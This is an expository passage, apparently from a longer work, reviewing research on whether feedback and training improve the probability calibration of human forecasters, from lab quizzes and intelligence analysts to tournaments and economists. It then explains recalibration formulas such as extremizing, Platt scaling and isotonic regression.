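Stone and Opel compared performance feedback with environmental feedback, in this case a lecture. They showed 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, in random order to 84 undergraduates who knew little about art. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance and Impressionism.

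Each person in one group then saw their own calibration curve and spent a few minutes with an experimenter, who advised them on how to improve, particularly by avoiding extreme probabilities. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the four periods. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points, with negative numbers for underconfidence.

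| Group | Hard slides, before | Hard slides, after | Easy slides, before | Easy slides, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 | 10.6 | 4.2 | −2.2 |
| Lecture | 17.6 | 18.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Control | 18.8 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence by 8 points on the hard slides, where it was high, and by 6 points on the easy slides, where it was low. The students who got feedback ended up slightly underconfident on the easy slides. That is weak evidence that they overcorrected, because the control group moved in the same direction and the difference between the two groups was not significant. The students with feedback had mostly stopped using extreme numbers. Most of their answers were between 30% and 70%, while the most common answers in the other two groups were 0% and 100%. They were no better at telling which period a work came from.

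Students who heard the lecture went from 57% to 71% correct on the hard slides. Their confidence rose as well, so they remained as overconfident as before on those slides and became more overconfident on the easy ones. Their Brier score on the hard slides still improved from 0.287 to 0.233, while the performance-feedback group's score improved from 0.293 to 0.259. The control group also improved a little, and only the lecture group improved significantly more than the control group did. A forecaster with an hour to spare may therefore gain more from studying the subject than from studying her calibration curve.

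### Seventy intelligence analysts

Performance feedback could reduce overconfidence in two ways. It could make people better at noticing when their certainty is justified, or it could make them less confident about everything. Either would look like success in a group that starts out overconfident. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) happened to use one task on which people started out overconfident and another on which they started out underconfident.

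Researchers tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who had an average of five years of experience, before and after a commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes three to four hours and includes six quizzes with outcome and performance feedback. It also teaches two techniques. In the first, trainees imagine choosing between winning a prize if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that awards the same prize with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they would rather spin the wheel, their confidence is too high. In the second, which the course calls a premortem, they assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

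Each test had 40 questions about the populations of large urban areas. Twenty were true-or-false statements, such as that New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, and the analysts rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For the other 20, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained an area's population. Half of the analysts took the first test at least a week before the course, and half took the second within about a day of finishing it. Kelly and Mandel had used an earlier experiment to match the two sets of questions for difficulty and familiarity.

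Over both tasks together, the gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction, fell from 33 points to 19. The two tasks gave very different results, though:

- **Ranges.** The analysts were badly overconfident. Over the two tests, their 90% ranges contained the true number only about 56% of the time. The course reduced this overconfidence by a large and highly significant amount.
- **True or false.** The analysts were underconfident, by 12 points on average over the two tests. After the course, they were significantly more underconfident than before. The size of the gap, regardless of direction, also grew, but that change was not quite significant.

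Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without improving their self-monitoring. If the analysts had become better at judging how much they knew, they should have become more confident on the true-or-false questions. The course content also points to a general shift. It told trainees that they would probably be overconfident, and its scoring tables had two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. It also told them to start with extremely wide ranges, which requires no insight into one's own knowledge. Kelly and Mandel remark that they would have judged the course highly effective if they had used only the range questions, and harmful if they had used only the true-or-false questions.

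The hard-easy effect cannot explain the true-or-false result. The analysts got 80% of those questions right before the course and 76% after it, so the second set was, if anything, slightly harder for them, which should have made them look less underconfident.

Kelly and Mandel also point out that the analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other (the correlation was −0.06 for the size of the gap and −0.10 for its direction). They take this as evidence against better self-monitoring, which should have helped the same people on both tasks. But a general loss of confidence should also have affected the same people on both tasks, so the lack of correlation fits neither explanation well. The analysts may instead have learned separate lessons for ranges and for true-or-false questions. However, with 20 questions per task, chance moves each analyst's accuracy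 by about 9 points on each test, which could hide a moderate correlation.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group of analysts who took both tests but not the course. The analysts weren't picked for poor scores, so regression to the mean is not the problem, but people change between tests even without training. Overconfidence fell by 2 to 3 points in Stone and Opel's control group, and it rose by 9 points among people without feedback in an experiment by Niu and Harvey. Changes of that size are unlikely to explain the large improvement on ranges, but they might explain part of the smaller change on the true-or-false questions.

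If the course did cause a general shift, it worked much like a crude formula that subtracts some confidence from every answer. Unlike a formula, it left no record of the amount, so nobody could adjust it for a different kind of question. Kelly and Mandel note that the analysts' everyday forecasts resemble the true-or-false questions more than the ranges, and that earlier research found those forecasts underconfident too.

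### A null result and a lasting one

In the two largest experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, neither of two kinds of feedback improved calibration (Martin and Mandel, 2025, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*). Participants decided which of two urban areas had more people and said how confident they were. One group got no feedback. A second learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. A third got the same feedback plus a score for each answer, designed to be easier to understand than the standard logarithmic score, and learned after each block whether they had been over- or underconfident overall. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against their own views, were better calibrated to begin with but did not improve more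 than others.

If the three groups were about equal in size, these experiments could reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stone and Opel's groups of 25 to 30 people could reliably detect only a difference about three times as large. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, so the larger studies deserve more weight on this kind of brief, automated feedback. They are weaker evidence about personal coaching. Martin and Mandel observe that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study. We would also expect a null result if the participants had little bias to remove.

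This result fits poorly with a pattern that Niu and Harvey had found in earlier research. Outcome feedback seemed to reduce bias when the questions were all of one kind, such as which of two countries is larger, but not when they were unrelated trivia. Martin and Mandel's questions were all of one kind, but feedback did not help.

Niu and Harvey's own inflation experiments had more success, with a task closer to real forecasting. Participants saw ten years of figures for each unnamed country, then forecast the next year's and gave the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true figure. In the first experiment, 46 people learned the true figures during the first half and 41 did not. In the second half, when nobody got feedback, the feedback group's forecasts were 0.24 points too high on average, compared with 0.37 for the others. The feedback group was 24 points overconfident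 in both halves, while the others went from 29 points to 38. Feedback seems to have stopped people from becoming more confident with practice.

A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied how often people got feedback. Getting it twice in ten forecasts reduced overestimation as much as getting it ten times. People apparently learned only that their forecasts were too high, and repeating this did not help further. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants had also done nearly all their learning in the first session.

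The same data can be used to test whether feedback improves self-monitoring, this time with a control group. Niu and Harvey plotted each country's overconfidence against how difficult it was to forecast. In the first experiment, the line for people given feedback had the same slope as the line for people without it, but was about 9 points lower. People learned from feedback that the task was harder than they had thought, but not which countries were harder than others. Their Brier score was 0.29, compared with 0.35 without feedback, and both are worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

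"Lasting" here means that the effect survived into the second half of one short online task. Niu and Harvey ask whether it would persist for hours or days. Learning to forecast lower may also have suited 2019, the year of every forecast, when inflation fell in 14 of the 20 countries. Niu and Harvey looked for signs that participants had noticed this during the task and found none. But anyone who still forecast lower in 2021, when inflation rose in much of the world, would have been correcting in the wrong direction.

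### What quizzes can show about forecasting

Quizzes are a good way to test whether feedback changes confidence, and how quickly. Researchers can assign feedback at random, choose how hard the questions are, and collect hundreds of answers before much else in a person's life changes. The answers are also mostly independent of each other, unlike the outcomes of many forecasts.

The size of a correction learned from trivia questions is unlikely to carry over to forecasting. Critics of the early research argued that people looked overconfident only because the questions were obscure, and Niu and Harvey's review shows that they were partly right. Overconfidence shrank greatly when researchers drew questions at random, since hand-picked sets tend to contain too many trick questions. As evidence against the critics, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites experiments by Lee Ross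 and colleagues, who collected more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and others' behaviour and found roughly 10 to 15 percent overconfidence. Another study found that people were less overconfident about the results of basketball games than about general knowledge. A person who learns from trivia to cut 15 points from her confidence may therefore cut too much when she makes forecasts.

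Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, doubted on theoretical grounds that calibration training was worthwhile. They showed that someone who learns every outcome before making the next judgment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent. For example, a quiz-taker who suspects that the questions are either all straightforward or all tricky, but doesn't know which, can give sensible probabilities and still expect to be overconfident or underconfident on the whole set. Kadane and Lichtenstein thought the experiments would be more useful to psychologists building theories of confidence than to people who assess probabilities for a living.

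Teachers of forecasting have since tried training people on real events, in tournaments where the answers arrive months later. Quizzes are still better for studying the narrower question of how people react when they learn their judgment is worse than they thought.

### Trusting a formula over one's own judgment

One possible reaction is to rely on a formula instead, but professionals rarely do so when they have the choice. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, cite a formula for detecting heart disease that worked very well while doctors in one emergency room had to use it. When its use became optional, they applied it to only 2.8% of patients. In a survey of emergency physicians in the United States, 96% knew of a simple and highly effective rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always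 or most of the time.

Sieck and Arkes suspected that people neglect formulas because they overrate their own judgment. They ran three experiments in which participants played lawyers and guessed whether prospective jurors, who were real survey respondents, would support assisted suicide for the terminally ill. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of premarital sex, and could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The equation was right about 74% of the time on new cases. Participants were right about 61% of the time without access to the equation and 65% with it. They would have done better by looking only at the juror's view of premarital sex, which gave the right answer 70% of the time.

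The first two experiments failed to reduce overconfidence, so they could not test the idea. In the first, with 114 students, some participants learned the right answer for each of 120 jurors. They were no less overconfident on the next 60, and they looked at the equation no more often. In the second, with 148 paid participants, some saw bar charts comparing their confidence with their accuracy, which had no apparent effect. Others had to pause occasionally and consider whether they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. They later looked at the equation more often but remained just as overconfident.

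In the third experiment, with 75 students, Sieck and Arkes made the feedback hard to ignore. After seeing a chart of their confidence and accuracy, half of the participants had to report both numbers from memory, then say whether they were over- or underconfident and by how much they should adjust. The equation became available only after this.

| On the test cases | Without this feedback | With this feedback |
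|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Were right | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |

Overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6, but average confidence did not change. The participants became better calibrated because they used the equation and so were right more often. In a separate check with no equation available, the same feedback lowered confidence by about 4 points and left accuracy about the same. So the feedback modestly lowered confidence, which was enough to improve people's answers when they had a good formula.

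The equation predicted jurors' opinions, while a recalibration map adjusts a probability that the forecaster has already chosen. But accepting either means letting a formula overrule one's own judgment, and the experiments suggest that overconfident people, who have the most to gain from recalibration, are also the most reluctant to accept it. An organisation can avoid this problem by correcting its forecasters' numbers without involving them, but a forecaster who works alone has to accept the correction herself.

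Even after the strongest feedback, people overestimated how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation. Sieck and Arkes asked participants in the third experiment to estimate this. Those who had received the feedback said 54% of the time, and those who had not said 61%. The true figures were about 20% and 25%, so the equation was right in at least three out of four disagreements.

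## Tournaments and professional track records

Most participants in the laboratory studies answered quiz questions for an hour or two, while some tournament and professional forecasters see their scores for years, on questions that matter to them or their employers. If feedback makes people calibrated, these forecasters' records should show it, but the records also reflect who kept forecasting, which questions they answered and what consequences they faced for mistakes.

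### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament among five research groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and submitted daily probabilities for world events. After two years the Good Judgment Project, run by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

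In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Don Moore, Samuel Swift and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. The forecasts covered 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA tried to avoid events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, which it considered too easy. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked. Most spent several hours a week forecasting, for $150 to $250 a year.

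Once ten questions had closed, the project showed forecasters their average Brier scores and ranked them on a leaderboard. It updated the scores whenever another question closed. This is more informative than outcome feedback but less informative than a calibration curve. A forecaster with a poor Brier score can't tell from the score whether to lower her confidence, raise it or read more news.

On average, the volunteers gave 65.4% to the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by 2.1 points, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%. A review of earlier studies, few of them about forecasting, had found overconfidence of 9 points. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the project, had found 12 points in an earlier study of political experts, and more than 20 when they made long-term forecasts in their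 own fields.

Much of the remaining overconfidence came from claims of certainty. Forecasters gave 100% to an outcome in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts made at 95%. If every forecast counts equally, the claims of certainty account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points of overconfidence. Accuracy was worst when people claimed certainty soon after a question opened. These forecasters could have removed a good part of their bias by never saying 100%.

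### What an hour of training did

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The training took an hour and came before anyone made a forecast. It encouraged people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models if they understood them. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. A short test then gave them feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

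| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by a little over 2 points both for people who worked alone and for those in teams, though the effect was statistically significant only for those who worked alone. About two thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. Working in teams raised confidence by less than a point and accuracy by about 2 points, probably because members shared information.

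Random assignment to the training rules out the explanation that more careful people signed up for it. Forecasters could still choose which questions to answer, and trained people might have been more likely to skip the ones they found hard. But that should have raised their average confidence, which instead fell.

The effect of the training lasted all year, much longer than any laboratory study had followed its participants. We can't credit it to performance feedback alone, because feedback was only one part of the hour of training. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scoring helped to preserve the effect, but every volunteer received scores, so they had no group without them for comparison.

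### Practice, and who keeps practising

Volunteers in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, although they should have been if seeing their scores gradually corrected overconfidence. Average confidence was 59.0% and accuracy 57.0% in the first month of the tournament, compared with 76.4% and 76.1% in the last month of the third year. The gap narrowed, but the later questions were different and evidently easier to get right, so this comparison does not show that the forecasters improved. Moore and colleagues are inconsistent about change within a single year, reporting better calibration at the end than at the start but later saying they found no evidence of improvement.

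The comparison between newcomers and veterans may be biased in two ways. People decided whether to return, and those with bad scores may have been less inclined to, which would make experience look more useful than it was. For the second and third years, the analysis also left out the "superforecasters", the project's name for its most accurate performers. The project chose them based on past results, so leaving them out removed the best veterans, which would make experience look less useful. The two effects might cancel out, or one might be much larger.

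Forecasting skill seems to persist from year to year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers 743 of the tournament's participants over two years and describes their skill as surprisingly consistent, with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness among the main predictors. The larger the lasting differences between people, the more a group's average depends on who stays in it.

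Karvetski (2022), in *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate*, studied 20,517 forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public website that grew out of the project. People who forecast only once on a question had an average Brier score of 0.46, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, while those who revised once scored 0.33, which is 28% lower. But people who revise may be more motivated, and they have seen later news. The advantage fell to 23% when Karvetski compared first and revised forecasts made on the same question on the same day. When he followed the same people as they revised their own forecasts, the largest gains came from revisions on the day of the original forecast, partly because some people had misread the question or misused the website. Thinking again evidently helps, but these forecasters were not learning from a track record, since the questions were still open.

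### A football season

Sports forecasters can find out within days whether they were right. For *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice ran a tournament on American college football to test whether training in an app, with no human instructor, would improve forecasts. In the tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks.

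The more challenging of the app's training programmes took less than 30 minutes. It modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so the students seem to have applied what they learned to a different subject. The researchers estimated the effect using coarsened exact matching, which compares students who received different training but were similar in other measured respects. This method can't adjust for unmeasured differences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, and caution is reasonable because Martin and Mandel found no benefit from brief automated feedback in much larger experiments.

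The students would have struggled to correct themselves from their results alone. With 52 forecasts, chance moves the share that comes true by about 6 percentage points, which is more than the overconfidence of any group in the Good Judgment Project. A student would have needed more than one season to notice a bias of that size.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Meteorologists are the usual example of well-calibrated professionals. Brier's forecaster of 1950 was not well calibrated, but meteorologists had become famous for their calibration by 1977, when Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published a study of rain forecasts. Moore and colleagues compare their volunteers with Murphy and Winkler's forecasters, whose average Brier score for the next day's rain was 0.13. The volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day.

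Comparing Brier scores is a weak way to compare calibration, because the score also depends on discrimination and on how predictable the events are. The outcome of a political question is often nearly settled by its last day, while tomorrow's rain may still be hard to predict.

Gideon Keren's 1987 study of bridge players compared experts with amateurs. The experts were close to perfectly calibrated about whether a pair would make the number of tricks it had bid, and the amateurs were overconfident. The study has since been used as evidence for both good and poor calibration. Moore and colleagues cite it for overconfidence, while *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* lists bridge players beside meteorologists as well calibrated.

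Rain forecasters and bridge players face the same kind of question hundreds of times and get a clear answer within a day or within minutes. They can therefore collect enough results to distinguish a bias from luck before the bias changes. Bias is easiest to correct under these conditions, so it would be surprising if feedback played no part. However, Keren compared different people, not the same people before and after years of play. Players who judge their chances badly lose, and some presumably give up before they become experts.

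### Economists who were half sure

Economists also receive regular feedback, but it does not seem to have had the same effect. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveys professional forecasters every quarter and asks them to divide 100% probability among ranges of outcomes, such as inflation of 2.5% to 2.9%. In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right two thirds of the time, compared with 84% for the tournament volunteers.

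The economists put too much probability on a narrow range, wherever that range was. They showed little sign of optimism about the economy, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), which also describes how the researchers split the data in half and gave priority to results that appeared in both halves. More experienced forecasters were right more often but also more confident, so they were no better calibrated.

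One likely reason decades of feedback didn't help economists is that they mostly receive outcome feedback. They learn from official statistics that growth was 2.1%, but not how often the range they favour contains the true figure. They also have fewer outcomes to learn from than the number of forecasts suggests, because a year's growth is a single outcome however many economists forecast it, and one recession can make nearly all of them wrong at once.

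The question format also matters. The analysts on Hubbard's course were overconfident only about ranges, and economists might likewise look much better if the survey asked whether growth would be above or below 2%.

Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) separates forecasts from the same survey by how far ahead the economists were looking. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, divided their squared errors between 1982 and 2022 by the variance of their probability distributions. If the economists judged their uncertainty correctly, this ratio should average one. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between two and four, so their errors were typically 1.4 to 2 times as large as they had allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead it was below one, so they were underconfident. The estimates are rough, particularly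 for inflation, where the uncertainty range around the ratio always included one.

If that pattern is real, a rule that widened every range by the same proportion would improve the long-term forecasts and make the short-term ones worse. An economist who became less confident about next quarter because her two-year forecasts had been overconfident would also make her short-term forecasts worse.

### Fifteen Canadian intelligence analysts

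The most detailed record of professional underconfidence comes from Canadian government intelligence analysts, for whom caution is part of the job. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The internal versions of their reports attached a number to each forecast, such as 1 out of 10 for "very unlikely". According to an article in Policy Options, Barnes was already tracking how the forecasts turned out when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, observe that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know their own biases.

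The analysts did very well, with probabilities on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for the variation in the events, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for miscalibration). The miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, which averaged 7.6 points. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen, but they were just as underconfident.

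Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on harder forecasts, with a median of 10.6 points, than on easier ones, with a median of 4.4. The hard-easy effect would lead us to expect the opposite. Underconfidence was also greater on the forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this reflects a professional norm of caution, perhaps because analysts have to defend their judgments to managers, colleagues and senior officials, and know how serious a mistake on an important issue could be. However, the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply playing safe.

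Accountability is a plausible explanation, but Mandel and Barnes did not test it. All 15 analysts worked under the same pressure, and no comparable group made the same forecasts anonymously. The analysts also lacked systematic feedback, so they may not have known how accurate they were.

Mandel and Barnes then extremized the forecasts, moving them away from 50% with this formula, where f is the original probability and t the corrected one:

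t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When a is 1, the forecasts stay the same, and larger values make them more extreme. Of the values tested, from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, 2.2 gave the best calibration. An original forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power of 2.2 gives odds of about 11 to 1, so the corrected forecast is 92%.

After recalibration, the typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.2, and the miscalibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.016 to 0.0018. Because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order and groups, discrimination does not change. The total score should therefore improve by almost a fifth, from 0.074 to about 0.060, with no new information about the Middle East.

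The office could not easily publish a forecast of 9.2 out of 10, so Mandel and Barnes also rounded each corrected value to the nearest number on the analysts' scale. This turned 6 out of 10 into 7.5, and 7.5 into 9. The rounded version worked almost as well, with a typical gap of 4.6 points. But it also turned 9 out of 10 into certainty, which an intelligence service might regret if the event did not happen.

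These gains are probably somewhat too large, because Mandel and Barnes chose the value of 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. With one adjustable number and 1,514 forecasts, the exaggeration is likely to be small. A bigger uncertainty is whether the bias would persist among later analysts and in quieter or more violent years. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction. They also warn that officials who have learned to read "likely" as "almost certain" would have to be told about the change, or they would correct the forecasts a second time.

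Tetlock and Mellers (*Judging political judgment*, 2014) doubted that the analysts' record was comparable with those of other forecasters. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half received a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the answers were fairly obvious. Experts rated 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but only afterwards, when hindsight can make an event look more predictable than it was. Tetlock and Mellers also noted that the best teams in the IARPA tournament achieved similar scores over similar periods.

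A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, partly addresses the concern about easy questions. It covers 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely" and the researchers converted into numbers. These forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident. The most authoritative judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest, which makes it less likely that trivial forecasts had inflated the scores but is little evidence of how difficult the whole set was.

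### Learning, selection and hedging

A group can become better calibrated without anyone learning. Suppose half of a tournament's 100 forecasters are perfectly calibrated and half are overconfident by 8 points, so the average overconfidence is 4 points. If 25 of the overconfident forecasters quit, the average falls to 2.7. That drop is more than half the effect of the Good Judgment Project's training. Forecasters leave professions too, and an employer may promote those who were best calibrated to begin with.

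Forecasters also influence which questions end up in their records. In the tournament, a forecaster working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others, so she had reason to answer only when she expected to beat that score. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts, and about a fifth of those with a number attached were too vague to score clearly. When Mandel and Barnes counted these as partly right, partly wrong or undecided, the analysts' Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good.

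The mix of questions can matter even in a very large record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas. Someone who mainly forecasts in one of those areas can't rely on the good average. A crowd may also be well calibrated because its members' errors cancel out, so its calibration doesn't show whether any of them learned.

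Incentives can raise or lower the confidence that forecasters report. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but a leaderboard rewards finishing near the top, and a forecaster who is far behind may do better by claiming certainty and hoping to get lucky. Moore and colleagues liken the early claims of 100% to swinging for a home run. Such a forecaster may already know that her stated confidence is too high.

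Intelligence analysts have the opposite reason to misstate their confidence. Tetlock and Mellers describe how political criticism after a conspicuous error teaches agencies a crude lesson, "don't make the last mistake". An agency that missed an attack becomes quicker to raise the alarm, and one that raised a false alarm becomes slower, whether or not its judgment was biased before. This informal correction responds to a single error, so it has the same weakness as moving Deming's funnel after every marble. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* raises a concern about training that warns analysts only against overconfidence. If the analysts were already underconfident, such training would probably make them vaguer.

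A tournament could separate learning from these other influences by giving calibration curves to a random half of its forecasters, requiring everyone to answer the same questions, and still scoring those who lose interest. The Good Judgment Project came close, but it randomly assigned training and teamwork and gave everyone scores.

Hedging also makes formal recalibration harder. If analysts shade their forecasts towards 50% to protect themselves, a manager who extremizes those forecasts removes that protection. Once the analysts find out, they may shade their forecasts further, and a formula fitted to their old habits would then correct too little.

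## Recalibration formulas applied to human forecasts

Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian analysts' forecasts more extreme with a formula that psychologists have used versions of since at least 1978. Most formulas for correcting human probabilities are related to it, and they are easiest to understand in log odds, a scale people rarely use to state forecasts.

### Log-odds and the recalibration map

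The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, 20% has −1.39 and 99% has 4.60. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a correction made on this scale can't push a forecast past 0% or 100%. The scale also spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 99% is about six times as big a step as going from 50% to 60%, which makes sense because it cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred.

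The standard recalibration map uses two numbers:

corrected log-odds = slope × stated log-odds + constant

Suppose the slope is 1.5, the constant is 0 and a forecaster says 70%. Her odds are 2.33 and her log-odds are 0.85. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives 1.27, which means odds of 3.56, or a probability of 78%. The table shows what three different maps do to other forecasts.

| Stated | Slope 1.5, constant 0 | Slope 0.5, constant 0 | Slope 1, constant −0.5 |
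|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25% | 6% |
| 30% | 22% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 65% | 55% | 48% |
| 70% | 78% | 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% | 85% |

A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50% (extremizes them), which helps an underconfident forecaster, and a slope below 1 moves them towards 50%, which helps an overconfident one. A non-zero constant moves every forecast in the same direction, so it suits someone who overestimates the probability of events such as rain or coups. In the last column, it moves a 60% forecast below 50%, to 48%.

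The constant works only if "yes" means the same kind of outcome across questions, so Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used the slope alone. Some of their questions asked which party would win an election, and neither party is the natural "yes". Mandel and Barnes also left out the constant, and their value of 2.2 is a slope.

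In machine learning, this method is called Platt scaling. It chooses the slope and constant that would have made the actual outcomes most probable, or that would have given the best Brier score. For the invented forecaster with 100 resolved questions, maximizing the probability of the outcomes gives a slope of 0.67 and a constant of −0.15. The standard errors are about 0.14 and 0.23, so the constant could easily be zero, but the slope is more than two standard errors below 1. The fitted formula would turn her 80% into 69% and her 95% into 86%. If she drops the constant and keeps only about 80% of the slope correction to allow for noise in her record, her slope is 0.73 and her 80% becomes 73%.

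### Isotonic regression

A map with two numbers can only describe simple biases. Many of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers went wrong mainly when they claimed certainty, and no single slope can fix 100% while leaving 95% alone. (It can't fix 100% at all, because the log-odds are infinite.)

Isotonic regression is more flexible, since it can fit any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. It starts from the observed frequency at each stated probability and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. If 14 of 20 events forecast at 60% happened, but only 12 of 20 forecast at 70% did, it pools the two groups and assigns both 26 out of 40, or 65%. Dimitriadis and colleagues used this method to draw their calibration curves.

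The invented forecaster's frequencies (15%, 35%, 45%, 70% and 85%) already rise, so isotonic regression would return them unchanged. It would therefore replace each of her stated probabilities with a frequency based on 20 forecasts. On new questions, chance errors in those five frequencies would add about 0.009 to her expected Brier score, compared with about 0.004 from chance errors in the simpler map's two numbers. Judging by her record, correcting her miscalibration could lower her score by at most 0.0055, so isotonic regression would probably make her forecasts worse and the simpler map might barely help.

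The curve is also least reliable at its ends. If she had made only six forecasts of 99% and all six events had happened, isotonic regression would turn every future 99% into 100%. An organisation with many thousands of resolved forecasts is less exposed to this problem and can use the more flexible curve.

### Why the average of a crowd is too timid

Recalibration formulas have worked most clearly on the averages of many people's forecasts. These averages tend to be too close to 50%, even when each person is well calibrated. Baron and colleagues give two explanations for this.

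One reason an average of forecasts can be too close to 50% is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the best possible forecast is 95%, and two people miss it by equal amounts in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, one saying 99.3% and the other 72%. The first is only 4.3 percentage points too high, while the second is 23 points too low, so their average is 86%. Averaging their log-odds instead would give 95%. In a large crowd whose errors were balanced in the same way, the median would also be about 95%.

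The other explanation is that each person knows only part of what the crowd knows. Suppose five forecasters start at 50%, and each has one piece of evidence that favours "yes" by odds of 1.5 to 1, so each says 60%. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had them all would multiply the odds, get 7.6 to 1 and say 88%. The average forecast is still 60%. Each forecaster is calibrated and right to say 60%, but the person who combines the forecasts should say 88%, which requires a slope of 5 on the log-odds scale.

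If all five forecasters had read the same newspaper article, 60% would be the right forecast and the correct slope would be 1, so a slope of 5 would overshoot by 28 points. The best slope therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which nobody can determine from the forecasts alone.

Baron and colleagues tested these ideas on 80 two-outcome questions from the first year of the IARPA tournament. For each question, they split the forecasters into higher and lower groups by self-rated expertise. The table shows the slope that gave each group's average forecast the best Brier score.

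| Forecasters | How combined | Best slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-rated expertise | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher self-rated expertise | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
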